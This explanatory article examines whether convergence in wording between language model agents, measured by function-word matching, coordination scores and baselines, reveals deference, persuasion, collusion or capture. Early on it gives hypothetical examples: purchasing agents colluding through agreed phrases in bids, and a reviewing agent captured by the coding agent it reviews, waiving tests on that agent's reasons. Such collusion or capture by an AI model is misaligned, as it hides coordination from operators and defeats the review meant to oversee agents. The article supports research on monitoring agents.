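# Convergence in wording and style between language model agents as a sign of influence

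## What is linguistic convergence, and why might it reveal influence?

Linguistic convergence is the tendency of people who talk or write to each other to grow more alike in their language. They may converge in accent, speaking rate, vocabulary, sentence structure, and how often they use small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Social psychologists have studied convergence since the 1970s, partly because how much each speaker changes seems to reflect their relationship, such as who wants the other's approval and who holds the higher rank. Language models now hold long conversations with one another, so the same measurements might show something about how they influence each other.

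Suppose one language model plans a company's database migration and a second reviews the plan. In its first messages, the reviewer writes about "the undo script" and "switching over". The planner replies that "the rollback path is load-bearing, so we gate the cutover on it". Two messages later, the reviewer writes, "Agreed, the rollback path is load-bearing, and gating the cutover on it is right," and approves the plan. The reviewer has replaced its own terms with the planner's. From the transcript alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the planner's argument persuaded the reviewer, the reviewer gave in to a more insistent partner, the two were secretly working together, or the reviewer simply repeated the text in front of it.

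### Deference, persuasion, collusion and capture

In this setting, an agent is a language model that acts in a continuing task or conversation with other language models. The planner and the reviewer are both agents.

Deference means giving way to another party because of its status or insistence rather than its reasons. The reviewer would be deferring if it approved the plan because the company had labelled the planner "senior architect". Persuasion is a change of position caused by another party's words. For example, the reviewer might treat the rollback step as optional, then come to think it necessary after the planner points out that nobody has ever tested the backup. Collusion is secret cooperation between agents toward an end their operator has not approved, as when two purchasing agents for rival firms use agreed phrases in their public bids to keep prices up. Capture happens when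 a reviewing agent comes to serve the views or interests of the agent it reviews. After a month of reviewing one coding agent's submissions, for example, it might start to waive tests for reasons the coding agent supplied.

An agent that defers and an agent that is persuaded may both say "agreed", so it is hard to tell them apart from their replies. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested this with questions that have an unspoken middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The answer is Madrid, and the middle step, Spain, appears nowhere in the conversation. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all asserted the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. Ni and Zou then decoded each agent's internal activations as it began its second answer, using a method that turns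 intermediate states into the words a model is poised to produce. In three of four models, the original middle step was still among the top 100 candidate words in agents that had given in, at rates 85, 22 and 24 percentage points higher than an unrelated control. In the fourth model, the trace was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer. They call this a represented premise rather than a belief, rightly, because a model can work out "Spain" from the question whatever it now makes of the answer. Still, the results show that an agent can change its stated answer while still representing a premise that led to the original one.

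In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed agents identical text attributed either to another agent or to the reading agent itself. The attribution changed how far the agent's answer moved, so part of the effect came from the source and not the argument. Agents also gave more weight to a stated track record than to professional credentials, though this can be sensible, which makes deference hard to separate from ordinary use of evidence. In another test, agents had to answer straight after reading their peers, before writing any reasoning. In one model, 65% of the answer changes that followed debate were already in place at that point, against 22% of the changes agents made when they reconsidered alone. An agent's own account of why it changed its mind may therefore come after the change, which gives an observer reason to look for other traces of influence. Wording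 is a candidate because it seems to reveal influence between people.

### Communication accommodation theory

The main social explanation of convergence is what is now called communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues founded in the 1970s. It holds that people adjust how they speak toward others (convergence) or away from them (divergence) partly for social reasons. A speaker diverges, for example, by broadening a regional accent in front of an outsider who looks down on it. Deliberately refusing to adjust also counts as divergence.

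*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025), the current statement of the theory, proposes that speakers are more likely to converge when they want to reduce social distance and more likely to diverge when they want to increase it. The oldest part of the theory concerns convergence toward people whom the speaker respects or admires, or who hold more power. Research on group identity later added divergence, because speakers can show which group they side with by keeping their own way of speaking. How much speakers converge or diverge also depends on their ability and on expectations about what suits the occasion.

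If the theory is right, an observer can infer speakers' motives from how they shift toward a partner's way of speaking. Michael Natale found in 1975 that speakers with a stronger need for approval moved further toward a partner's loudness and pause length. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a larger-scale example from 1970s New York, where Puerto Ricans adopted the dialect of African Americans, whom people saw as the more powerful group.

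Even the people in a conversation cannot always safely infer why a speaker has converged with them. Giles and Philip Smith described an experiment in which French Canadian listeners heard an English Canadian switch to French. The listeners warmed to the speaker much more if they thought the switch came from a wish to break down cultural barriers than if they thought the situation had forced it. Because the speech was the same in both cases, the listeners had to infer the cause themselves, as does someone reading a transcript of two agents.

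Researchers have begun to apply the measurements to language models. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) uses them on conversations between people and models to see which side adapts to the other. The motives that the theory attributes to people are harder to apply to models, because nobody has shown that a language model wants approval or feels social distance.

### Shared content words and shared function words

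Speakers can converge on the names they use for things or on the grammatical style of their sentences. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan studied convergence on names, which they called lexical entrainment. Partners who repeatedly refer to the same object settle on one expression for it, shorten it as they repeat it, and revise it when they switch to a new partner. In an earlier experiment by Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson, two players described positions in a maze to each other. Some pairs came to describe positions by figures, such as an "upside down T shape", and others by paths and steps from a corner. Both players in a pair ended up using the same scheme, even when it was quite idiosyncratic.

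The reviewer's use of "rollback path" and "cutover" is entrainment of this kind. Shared terms like these are easy to spot, but they are weak evidence that one party defers to the other, because any two parties working on the same problem need common names for its parts.

In 2002, Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker turned to function words, the short words that hold a sentence together whatever its topic. Researchers usually group these words into classes called style markers, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, and count uses of each class regardless of the particular word. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) illustrates this with a film in which one character says "At least you were outside" and the other answers "It doesn't make much difference where you are". Both lines contain a quantifier, though not the same one. The second character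 could have expressed the same meaning without a quantifier by saying "It doesn't really matter where you are".

Function words are useful for detecting influence because they depend much less on topic than nouns and verbs do. People also barely notice them. Hardly anyone can say how many prepositions their last sentence contained, so speakers are unlikely to be controlling how many they use. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker expected matching to increase as people became more engaged with each other. Engagement is broader than agreement, since two people in a close argument are also engaged.

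### Social strategy or automatic priming

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed that convergence mostly needs no motive. On their account, hearing an utterance activates representations in the listener, such as a word, a sentence structure, or a way of picturing the situation. An active representation is easier to use again, so the listener tends to reuse it when replying. This effect, called priming, is largely automatic and takes almost no effort. Because each speaker primes the other, their language converges without either having to model the other's mind.

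Much of the support comes from experiments that leave little room for a social motive. In one, by Holly Branigan and colleagues, participants took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly reading from a script. Participants tended to reuse the grammatical form the partner had just used. If the partner had described a cowboy "offering the banana to the robber", for example, they were more likely to put the recipient last in their own description than if the partner had mentioned the robber before the banana. The effect was stronger when both descriptions used the same verb. Pickering and Garrod take this as a sign that convergence at one level promotes convergence at others, so that shared words encourage shared grammar and, eventually, a shared understanding of the situation.

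On this account, people can converge in language and still differ in everything an overseer would care about. Pickering and Garrod point out that someone lying about their position in the maze would still describe the false position using their partner's scheme. Two people arguing about rival political parties need to use the same names for the parties in order to disagree. Two people may also both talk about "John" without noticing that they mean different men.

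Other psychologists objected at once that priming could not fully explain convergence. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, replied that the account ignores how flexibly speakers adapt to their particular partner. A second reply, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), argued for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate. Some of Branigan's later results fit these objections. When two speakers took turns describing cards to a third person, hearing but not addressing each other, priming still occurred but was weaker.

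Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used film scripts to test whether convergence depends on seeking social approval. A scriptwriter writes both sides of a conversation and gains no approval from either character, so purely strategic convergence should not appear in scripts. But across some 220,000 exchanges from 617 films, characters converged on all nine classes of function words that the study counted, though less than real Twitter users did. This is evidence against the idea that convergence needs a live social reward. It does not establish that convergence is purely a reflex, because writers may have absorbed how conversation sounds, including its social patterns, and reproduced it on the page. A language model trained on human conversation could be doing much the same.

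Both mechanisms may well operate, each on different features of language. In 2.3 million Reddit conversations, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues found that commenters matched the function words of the previous comment more when they replied quickly, and matched its formality more when they replied slowly. The two kinds of matching had almost no correlation. The researchers conclude that people match function words automatically and formality strategically. Quick and slow replies probably also differ in subject and care, so this inference is plausible but not conclusive.

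Whether convergence is social or automatic affects how much an observer of agents can infer from an echo. Suppose half of all approving reviewers have deferred to the planner, and 90% of those echo its phrases. If only 20% of the other approving reviewers also echo them, an echo raises the probability of deference from 50% to 82%. If copying is automatic and 80% of the others echo, it raises the probability only to 53%. On the social account, convergence varies with the speaker's attitude toward the partner, while on the automatic account it varies with what the speaker has just heard. If social motives only strengthen or weaken an automatic process, the level of convergence in a single conversation is weak evidence of influence, and any useful evidence must come from comparisons, for example between the same reviewer's replies to a "senior" and a "junior" planner.

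### Five causes of similar wording

Back in the migration case, at least five things could have made the reviewer sound like the planner.

One explanation is that the planner influenced the reviewer. Something in the planner's argument or standing changed what the reviewer thought or was willing to say, and the reviewer's wording changed with it.

Automatic copying needs no such change. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) shows that, at least for answers, repeated text alone can have a large effect. Earlier tests of conformity in language models had a peer repeat a wrong answer. Hu and Qu kept the repeated answer but removed the peer. Across six models, this led to harmful revisions in 66.5% of cases where the model had started out correct, compared with 10.3% when the model was just asked again. Presenting the answer as the view of an expert panel raised the figure further,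 so the source also had some effect.

A shared topic also makes texts alike, since two agents discussing a migration will both write "rollback". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this by comparing each line of dialogue with the partner's next reply and then with a later reply in the same conversation. The later reply was still likely to be on the same subject, but convergence was always lower for it, sometimes much lower, so topic could not explain all of the convergence.

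When agents share an origin, their similarity predates the conversation. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that people who match and like each other were already alike before they met. Two copies of one language model are an extreme case. They have the same habits of phrasing from the first message, and they may also revise their views in similar ways without any contact. To separate this similarity from influence, researchers can measure what agents do when they cannot see each other. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for answers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o and questions on which the copies had disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the changes they made after seeing their peers' answers, 55% were on questions where the same agent also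 changed its answer when alone. Other models changed between 12% and 74% of their answers when reconsidering alone, so a baseline from one model cannot be used for another.

Finally, similarity can come from selection, when agents that are already alike end up together. A company that routes each plan to the reviewer that has approved similar plans before may pair agents that already write alike. People also sort themselves on Reddit, where each forum has its own norms. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues therefore accounted for differences between forums in their statistical model, so that two users of a formal forum would not count as converging merely because everyone there writes formally.

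## How is convergence measured, and in which direction?

All five causes make two texts similar, so similarity alone doesn't show influence. For better evidence, researchers check whether one speaker's language depends on what the other has just written. They also compare the pair's similarity with a baseline, the similarity two speakers would show without influencing each other.

### Language style matching

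Psychologists most often use language style matching (LSM), which compares how often two speakers use each class of function words over a whole conversation. If a class makes up a share *a* of one speaker's words and a share *b* of the other's, then

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose articles make up 8% of the planner's words and 6% of the reviewer's. The language style matching (LSM) score for articles is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Researchers repeat this for each class of function words, usually nine of them, and average the results. Because the formula divides the gap by the sum of the two percentages, the same gap lowers the score more in a rare class. Quantifiers at 3% and 1% score 0.5.

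Swapping the two speakers leaves the LSM score unchanged, so it can't show which one moved toward the other. If the reviewer later raised its use of articles to 7.5%, LSM would rise to 0.97. If the planner instead lowered its use to 6.5%, LSM would rise to nearly the same value, 0.96.

LSM can be high even when nobody has converged. *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) describes an extreme case in which one person uses a marker in half of their messages and the other uses it only in reply to messages that lack it. The second person is diverging from the first, but both use the marker half the time, so LSM is close to its maximum of 1. In the paper's simulated conversations, where the amount of convergence was known, LSM was highest when there was none, because the speakers started with identical habits and any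 response to a partner moved them apart. The paper concludes that LSM measures how alike a pair is, not how far either person has moved.

Some researchers apply the formula to neighbouring turns instead of whole conversations, which restores the order of events but leaves little text for each comparison. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, did this with film scripts, among other dialogues. The scripts' turns averaged 11 words, so adding one article changed a turn's article rate by nine percentage points. The scripted replies matched the previous line better than randomly chosen lines did in only one of nine word classes, auxiliary verbs. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had found convergence in all nine in the same collection of scripts. Blevins and colleagues attributed their weak result to the artificiality of scripts, but the two studies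 could just as well differ because the earlier one used a different score and far more exchanges.

### The coordination score

The coordination score works on exchanges, each consisting of one speaker's turn and the other's immediate reply. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011) introduced the approach for Twitter, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Echoes of Power*, adapted it to group discussions. For a style marker *m*, the coordination of speaker B toward speaker A is

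P(B uses m | A just used m) − P(B uses m)

The first term is the probability that B's reply contains the marker when A's turn did, and the second is the probability that B's reply to A contains it whether or not A's turn did. A turn counts as using the marker if it has at least one word from the class.

Let A be the planner, B the reviewer, and the marker quantifiers. The table gives invented counts for 100 replies in each direction.

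| | Reply has a quantifier | Reply has none |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer replies, planner just used one | 36 | 24 |
| Reviewer replies, planner did not | 14 | 26 |
| Planner replies, reviewer just used one | 31 | 19 |
| Planner replies, reviewer did not | 29 | 21 |

The planner used a quantifier in 60 turns, and the reviewer used one in 36 (60%) of its replies to those turns. The reviewer used one in 50 of its 100 replies overall, so its score toward the planner is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. In the other direction, the planner used a quantifier in 31 (62%) of its 50 replies to reviewer turns that contained one, compared with 60% overall, so its score is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the reviewer responds to the planner's choices, while the planner barely responds to the reviewer's.

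The score measures only immediate responses, because B's baseline comes from the same conversation. Suppose the reviewer adopted the planner's frequent use of quantifiers in its first message and kept it. Its later replies would contain quantifiers whatever the planner had just written, so the score could be zero even though the reviewer had fully adopted this habit. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* points out that two speakers can also keep growing more alike while the turn-by-turn score stays flat.

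A's habits also limit B's score, which cannot exceed the share of A's turns that lack the marker (0.40 for the reviewer's score and 0.50 for the planner's). If A used the marker in every turn, B's score would be zero whatever B did. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues consider this appropriate, since nobody could then see how B replies when A leaves the marker out. But it is a problem when measuring agents, because their long messages nearly always contain a common marker such as an article.

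Doyle and colleagues showed that this makes markers hard to compare, because the score equals the difference between B's rates of using the marker after A's turns with and without it, multiplied by the share of A's turns without it. Here the reviewer used a quantifier in 60% of replies after the planner had used one and in 35% otherwise, a difference of 0.25. Multiplying that by 0.40, the share of the planner's turns without a quantifier, gives a score of 0.10. If the planner had used quantifiers in 90% of its turns, the same difference would have given a score of 0.025.

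*Echoes of Power* combines scores for eight word classes. It leaves out negation, which is rare and carries meaning. Some people hardly ever use a given class, such as quantifiers, so their score for it can't be estimated. The paper therefore calculates the average in three ways: dropping those people, filling the gap with the group's average, or using only the classes that have a score. Each speaker counts equally in group scores, so a few talkative people do not dominate.

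### How much text a score needs

Two speakers who ignore each other will still get a score above or below zero by chance. If both use a marker half the time, the standard error of the score (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of exchanges, or 0.11 for 20 exchanges and 0.025 for 400.

In the worked example, the standard errors are about 0.04 for the reviewer's score and 0.05 for the planner's. The reviewer's score of 0.10 is probably more than chance. But the gap of 0.08 between the two directions has a standard error of about 0.06, so even 100 exchanges each way are too few to show that the reviewer moved more than the planner.

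Scores in real conversations tend to be below 0.10. In English conversations between people and ChatGPT, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found an average function-word score of 0.068 for ChatGPT toward its users and 0.035 for users toward ChatGPT. A single marker needs about 800 exchanges for a score of 0.035 to be twice its standard error.

Averaging several markers reduces the amount of text needed. If eight markers varied independently, their average would be as precise after 50 exchanges as a single marker's score after 400. But a longer or more carefully written reply tends to contain more of every marker, so the markers rise and fall together. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.2, the average would need about 120 exchanges to reach the same precision.

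The English scores for ChatGPT and its users come from 5,000 conversations of about six exchanges each. Even with eight independent markers, the standard error for a single conversation of that length would be 0.07, twice the users' average score. Researchers can therefore estimate the average over thousands of conversations precisely, but they can learn almost nothing about convergence in any one conversation.

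### Regression and hierarchical models

A regression can answer the same question as the coordination score: does a marker in one turn predict the marker in the next? The usual form is

log-odds(B uses m) = α + β × (1 if A just used m, 0 if not)

Here α is B's baseline and β measures convergence. In the example, the reviewer's odds of using a quantifier are 36 to 24 when the planner has used one, and 14 to 26 when it has not. The first odds are 2.8 times the second, and β is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.02. For the planner, β is 0.17. Unlike the coordination score, β has no upper limit that depends on how common the marker is.

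Researchers can also add terms for message length, the task, or what B wrote in its previous turn. They can let β differ between planners labeled "senior" and planners labeled "junior" to test whether the label changes how strongly the reviewer converges.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, used a regression to study grammar over longer stretches. They split each conversation in half and discarded the middle 2%, so that a reply to the previous sentence would not count as lasting change. For each grammatical rule in a speaker's second half, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half of the same conversation, then made the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation. Counting only the other speaker's text matters particularly for language models because they also condition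 on their own earlier output. In human telephone calls, the coefficient for "same conversation" was 0.228, so the odds of finding the rule were about 26% higher in the same call than in an unrelated one. For GPT-4o agents talking to each other, the coefficient was 0.198.

Another regression method is the Granger test, which checks whether one side's past style helps predict the other's next message. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, used it to add direction to LSM scores and found that models adapted to people more often than people adapted to models. Their 8,011 conversations averaged about 3.4 exchanges each, which is very short for a test that looks for patterns over time. Even in a long conversation, one side's style may predict the other's only because both are responding to the same event and one responds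 first.

When each pair has exchanged only a few messages, fitting a separate regression for each pair gives imprecise estimates. *Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation* (Doyle and Frank, 2016) gives an example in which Bob uses a pronoun in 8 of 10 replies to messages from Alice that contain one, and in 5 of 10 replies to messages that do not. The estimate of β is about 1.4, but its standard error is about 1.0, so Bob may not be converging.

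The hierarchical model of Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank deals with this by estimating all pairs together. Each pair has its own β, but the model assumes that these values cluster around a group average, the group averages around an average for the marker, and the marker averages around zero. The less data a pair has, the more the model pulls its estimate toward the group average. If pairs like Alice and Bob averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate for Bob would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4.

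The researchers tested the model on simulated data from 500 pairs averaging five exchanges each. The model recovered the true strength of convergence about equally well for rare and common markers, whereas the coordination score shrank as markers became more common. On real Twitter conversations, both measures found convergence on all 14 classes tested. But the two sets of class scores correlated at only 0.40, so which classes seem to converge most depends heavily on the measure.

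Pulling estimates toward an average works well for comparing groups, but less well for finding the one reviewer that behaves unlike the rest, because an unusual pair with few messages will look ordinary.

Doyle and Frank later changed the model to count words instead of checking whether each reply contains the marker, since a long reply nearly always does. In their simulations, the new version gave accurate estimates for replies of one to 50 words.

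They also asked whether using one word from a class, such as the pronoun "he", leads a partner to use more pronouns in general or just more of "he". On Twitter, using one word from a class had no detectable effect on a partner's use of the other words in it. In telephone calls the effect was slightly negative. A class score may therefore mostly reflect people repeating particular small words, which is a simpler process than matching a partner's style.

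How researchers prepare the text can also affect the score. Almost a fifth of the utterances in the telephone calls were brief acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". The average class score was −0.051 with these included and 0.029 without them, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Agents that send each other one-line confirmations would present the same problem.

### Overlap in wording and grammar

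N-gram overlap measures the reuse of phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and the simplest score is the share of a reply's n-grams that also appear in the previous turn. Suppose the planner writes "gate the cutover on the rollback path". If the reviewer answers "gate the cutover on the tests", four of its five two-word sequences come from the planner, so the overlap is 0.80. If the reviewer answers "don't gate the cutover on the rollback path", the overlap is six out of seven, or 0.86, although the reviewer is rejecting the proposal. If the reviewer answers "delay the switch until we can undo it", it accepts the planner's idea, but the overlap is zero.

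Researchers can measure the direction of convergence by recording who used each phrase first. *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (2022) does this for students teaching a robot. An expression counts as shared once both sides have used it, and the side that used it first is its initiator. If each side initiates about half of the shared expressions, the process is symmetric. With agents, this method can be misleading because a phrase may come from instructions that both agents received, in which case whichever agent uses it first will seem to have introduced it.

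The same approach works for grammar if researchers replace each word with its part of speech. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) uses ALIGN, a software library that computes both kinds of overlap between neighbouring turns. In real conversations between children and adults, overlap in words fell as the children got older, while overlap in grammatical sequences rose. Whether convergence appears to fall or rise with age therefore depends on which kind of overlap researchers measure.

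People can converge on function words without repeating each other's phrases. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues checked this for conjunctions in discussions between Wikipedia editors. Only 3.5% of exchanges repeated a two-word sequence containing a conjunction, and the differences they had found between groups remained when they removed those exchanges.

To compare whole distributions, such as how often each speaker uses every grammatical rule, researchers can use Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two speakers' distributions and M is the average of the two, then

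JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all the rules, of p × log₂(p/m), with p and m standing for the rule's share in P and in M. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For example, suppose the planner begins 20% of its sentences with a condition, such as "if the test fails", and the reviewer begins 50% of its sentences that way. Counting just these two types of sentence, the divergence is 0.07. If the reviewer comes down to 30%, it falls to 0.01.

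Like LSM, the divergence is the same whichever speaker comes first, so it does not show which speaker changed style. Measuring it also requires a lot of text, because two samples from the same writer will differ by chance, especially if they are small. Kandra and colleagues therefore pooled 506 conversations between the same two agents, which they had prompted to write in different styles. They divided the conversations into 200-word sections and recalculated the divergence on 100 random resamples to see how much it varied. The divergence fell steadily through the conversation, with the largest drop at the start.

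### Similarity in meaning

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them. In the simplest version, each list records which words a text contains. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) gives the example of "pinocchio nose above" and "window pinocchio nose". The phrases have three words each and share two, so their similarity is 0.67.

Sentence embeddings extend this to meaning. A trained model converts each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity between embeddings can therefore show that "the undo script" and "the rollback path" are close in meaning, which word overlap would miss. However, a sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings because they are about the same thing. A reviewer who objects to each of the planner's points may therefore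 score as more similar to the planner than one who approves the plan in a few general words. Embeddings also discard much of the difference in style that function words capture.

These automatic measures cannot fully replace reading. *Mimicry in online conversations* (2016) compared a word-overlap score, word vectors and LSM with human judges, and all three were much worse than the judges at detecting mimicry.

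### Baselines

Any of these scores needs a baseline before it can count as evidence of influence. For conversations between people, researchers often use pseudo-pairs, which combine one person's half of a conversation with a stranger's half of another. Their similarity cannot come from interaction. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* builds 66 pseudo-pairs from a game in which people describe objects to each other. It keeps the players' original roles and combines only descriptions of the same object. If the objects differed, the pseudo-pairs would lack a shared topic as well as a shared history, and real partners would look more influenced than they were. Blevins and colleagues' random baseline has this weakness because it draws a line from anywhere in the dataset.

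In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a convergence score. They had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other over many rounds, a game that human pairs had also played. As a baseline, they made pseudo-pairs by matching rounds from different pairs on the shape, the stage of the game, the number of turns, and whether the guess succeeded. The agents' labels overlapped almost completely, but the overlap was statistically indistinguishable between real pairs and pseudo-pairs. Human partners overlapped more than human pseudo-pairs, and the difference grew as they played. Apparently the agents used the same labels because they would have described the shapes that way to anyone. Because the agents' overlap was near its maximum, however, a small effect of the partner could have gone unnoticed.

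Another form of shuffling keeps the partners together and scrambles the order of their turns. *The More Similar, the Better?* (2023) did this 1,000 times for each couple and measured how similar neighbouring turns were in meaning. In a pleasant conversation, every couple's real score was higher than all 1,000 of its shuffled scores. In a conversation about a conflict, this was true of 41 couples out of 49. The other eight had exchanged only about 30 pairs of turns on average, compared with 77, so the test probably had too little data. Scrambling keeps the speakers and the general subject constant, but neighbouring turns also tend to share a narrower subject, such as one complaint. Some of the difference may therefore come from topic rather than from one partner adapting to the other.

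A baseline can also come from the speaker's own earlier text. If the reviewer used articles at a rate of 6% before it interacted with the planner and 7.5% afterwards, while the planner stayed at 8%, then the reviewer has closed three quarters of the gap. This comparison shows who moved and detects lasting shifts that the coordination score misses. It also removes initial similarity, whether from shared origin or selection. But writing changes with the task. A reviewer that moves from asking questions to drafting a report will probably use more articles whatever the planner does, so the earlier text has to come from a similar stage of similar work.

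Observing the same speaker with another partner avoids much of that problem. The reviewer gets the same plan twice, once from a planner that writes in long conditional sentences and once from one that writes in short commands. If the reviewer's style differs between the two, the difference must come from the partner or from chance, which repeated runs can rule out. This is difficult with people, because they remember the first conversation, but researchers can restart a language model from the same point as often as they like. They can also pair the model with a copy of itself as a baseline, which matters most when two different models talk.

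The reviewer copies whichever planner it is reading, so even this comparison does not separate influence on the reviewer's judgement from automatic copying. To separate them, researchers also need to know what the reviewer decided. If the reviewer picks up a planner's phrases as often when rejecting the plan as when approving it, the phrases are not evidence that the planner persuaded the reviewer.

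## Among people, does convergence show who has power?

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used the coordination score to test a prediction from communication accommodation theory that people echo a partner's style more the less power they have relative to that partner. Power can come from status, such as a judge's rank, or from dependence, when one person needs something that another can refuse. The opposite was also plausible, because high-status people may adapt to their listeners to be understood. Earlier studies were too small to settle the question, including one that used 15 Watergate transcripts with only four speakers.

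### Wikipedia editors and Supreme Court lawyers

The researchers studied 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices in 204 US Supreme Court cases. Some Wikipedia editors are administrators (admins), who can delete pages and block other editors. The community elects admins publicly, so the researchers knew when each one gained status. In court, the Justices can interrupt the lawyers, and they decide the case.

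In the court results, as predicted, lawyers converged with Justices significantly more than Justices did with lawyers, and lawyers converged more with the Chief Justice than with the other Justices.

On Wikipedia, editors converged more with admins than with non-admins, again as predicted. But admins also converged more with other people than non-admins did, contrary to the prediction. Treating strong convergence as a sign of low rank would therefore have placed admins below non-admins.

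The explanation seems to be that some people converge more than others whatever their status, and that these people are more likely to become admins. Future admins already converged more than other editors before their election. During the elections, the eventual winners converged more with the people discussing their candidacy than the eventual losers did.

The researchers compared the same editors before and after promotion to separate the effect of status from these personal habits. New admins converged less with others than they had before, and others converged more with them. The largest change came in the second month after the election. Candidates who lost converged more afterward.

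This comparison is the best evidence in the study, because stable differences between people cannot explain the result. The losing candidates also help rule out the idea that candidates try to please everyone until the vote and then relax, because in that case the losers should have relaxed too.

The researchers also tested whether dependence affects convergence, using comparisons in which the status difference stayed largely the same. Lawyers most need to win over the Justices who lean against them, and they converged more with Justices who eventually voted against their side than with those who voted for it. The opposing Justices converged less with the lawyers than the favourable ones did. In Wikipedia elections, where people can change their votes, editors converged more with those who had voted the other way than with those who had voted the same way.

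Some differences were hard to interpret. Female lawyers converged more with Justices than male lawyers did, and Justices converged more with male lawyers than with female lawyers. This could reflect a difference in power or in habits of speech. Editors who posted more also converged more, among both admins and non-admins.

The study reports significance levels but no effect sizes. Noble and Fernández (2015) repeated the Wikipedia comparison with their own word lists in *Centre Stage* and did report effect sizes. The average coordination score was 0.0185 toward admins and 0.0048 toward non-admins, but scores varied so much between editors that these averages were only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen admin receives more convergence than a randomly chosen non-admin about 56% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

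### Predicting who has the higher status

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also tested how well convergence predicts status. They took pairs of people who had talked to each other and held different ranks, and trained a classifier to pick the higher-ranking person, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. The classifier used only which person converged more on each of the eight markers and on their average. For comparison, they trained one classifier on turn lengths and how often each person used the markers, and another on all the words each person used.

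| Information used | Wikipedia | Court | Trained on court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who converges more | 57.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| Marker rates and turn lengths | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| All words | 51.4% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

In the court data, the words alone were almost enough to predict status, because lawyers use phrases such as "Your honor". These cues were useless on Wikipedia. When the researchers trained the classifier in one setting and tested it in the other, only convergence predicted status better than chance. This supports a general but weak link between convergence and power. The classifier also had an easier task than a real observer. Every pair differed in rank, so it only had to decide which person ranked higher, and the researchers used only pairs with enough exchanges to calculate a score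 for every marker.

Two people familiar with Wikipedia were right only about 70% of the time in an informal test, so the text may contain few signs of rank.

### How turn length can look like convergence

Long turns tend to get long replies, and a long turn is more likely to contain any given kind of word. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that people would therefore seem to converge even on words whose second letter is "r".

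Suppose every word a lawyer or a Justice speaks has a 5% chance of being a quantifier, whatever the other person has just said. A turn of five words then contains a quantifier 23% of the time, and a turn of 30 words does so 79% of the time. Suppose also that half of each side's turns are short (five words) and half are long (30 words), and that the lawyer gives a long reply to 80% of the Justice's long turns and a short reply to 80% of the short ones.

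If the Justice has just used a quantifier, there is a 78% chance that the Justice's turn was long. The lawyer's reply is therefore probably long too, and it contains a quantifier 60% of the time. Overall, 51% of the lawyer's replies contain one. The lawyer's coordination score is the difference, 0.09, even though the Justice's quantifiers had no effect on the lawyer's.

Now suppose the Justice matches the length of the lawyer's turns only 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the Justice's score toward the lawyer is 0.03. The lawyer seems to defer to the Justice's style, but the two differ only in how often they match the length of each other's turns. If the scores were calculated only from replies of the same length, both would be zero.

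Gao and colleagues checked for this in the Wikipedia and court data. They measured how much knowing whether a turn contained a marker helps predict whether the reply contains it, then repeated the calculation with reply length held constant. In court, the scores for impersonal pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs fell to about a fifth to a seventh of their original values. When non-admins replied to admins on Wikipedia, the scores for five of the eight markers became indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two directions also shrank sharply in both settings, and they concluded that differences in length matching could explain almost all of it.

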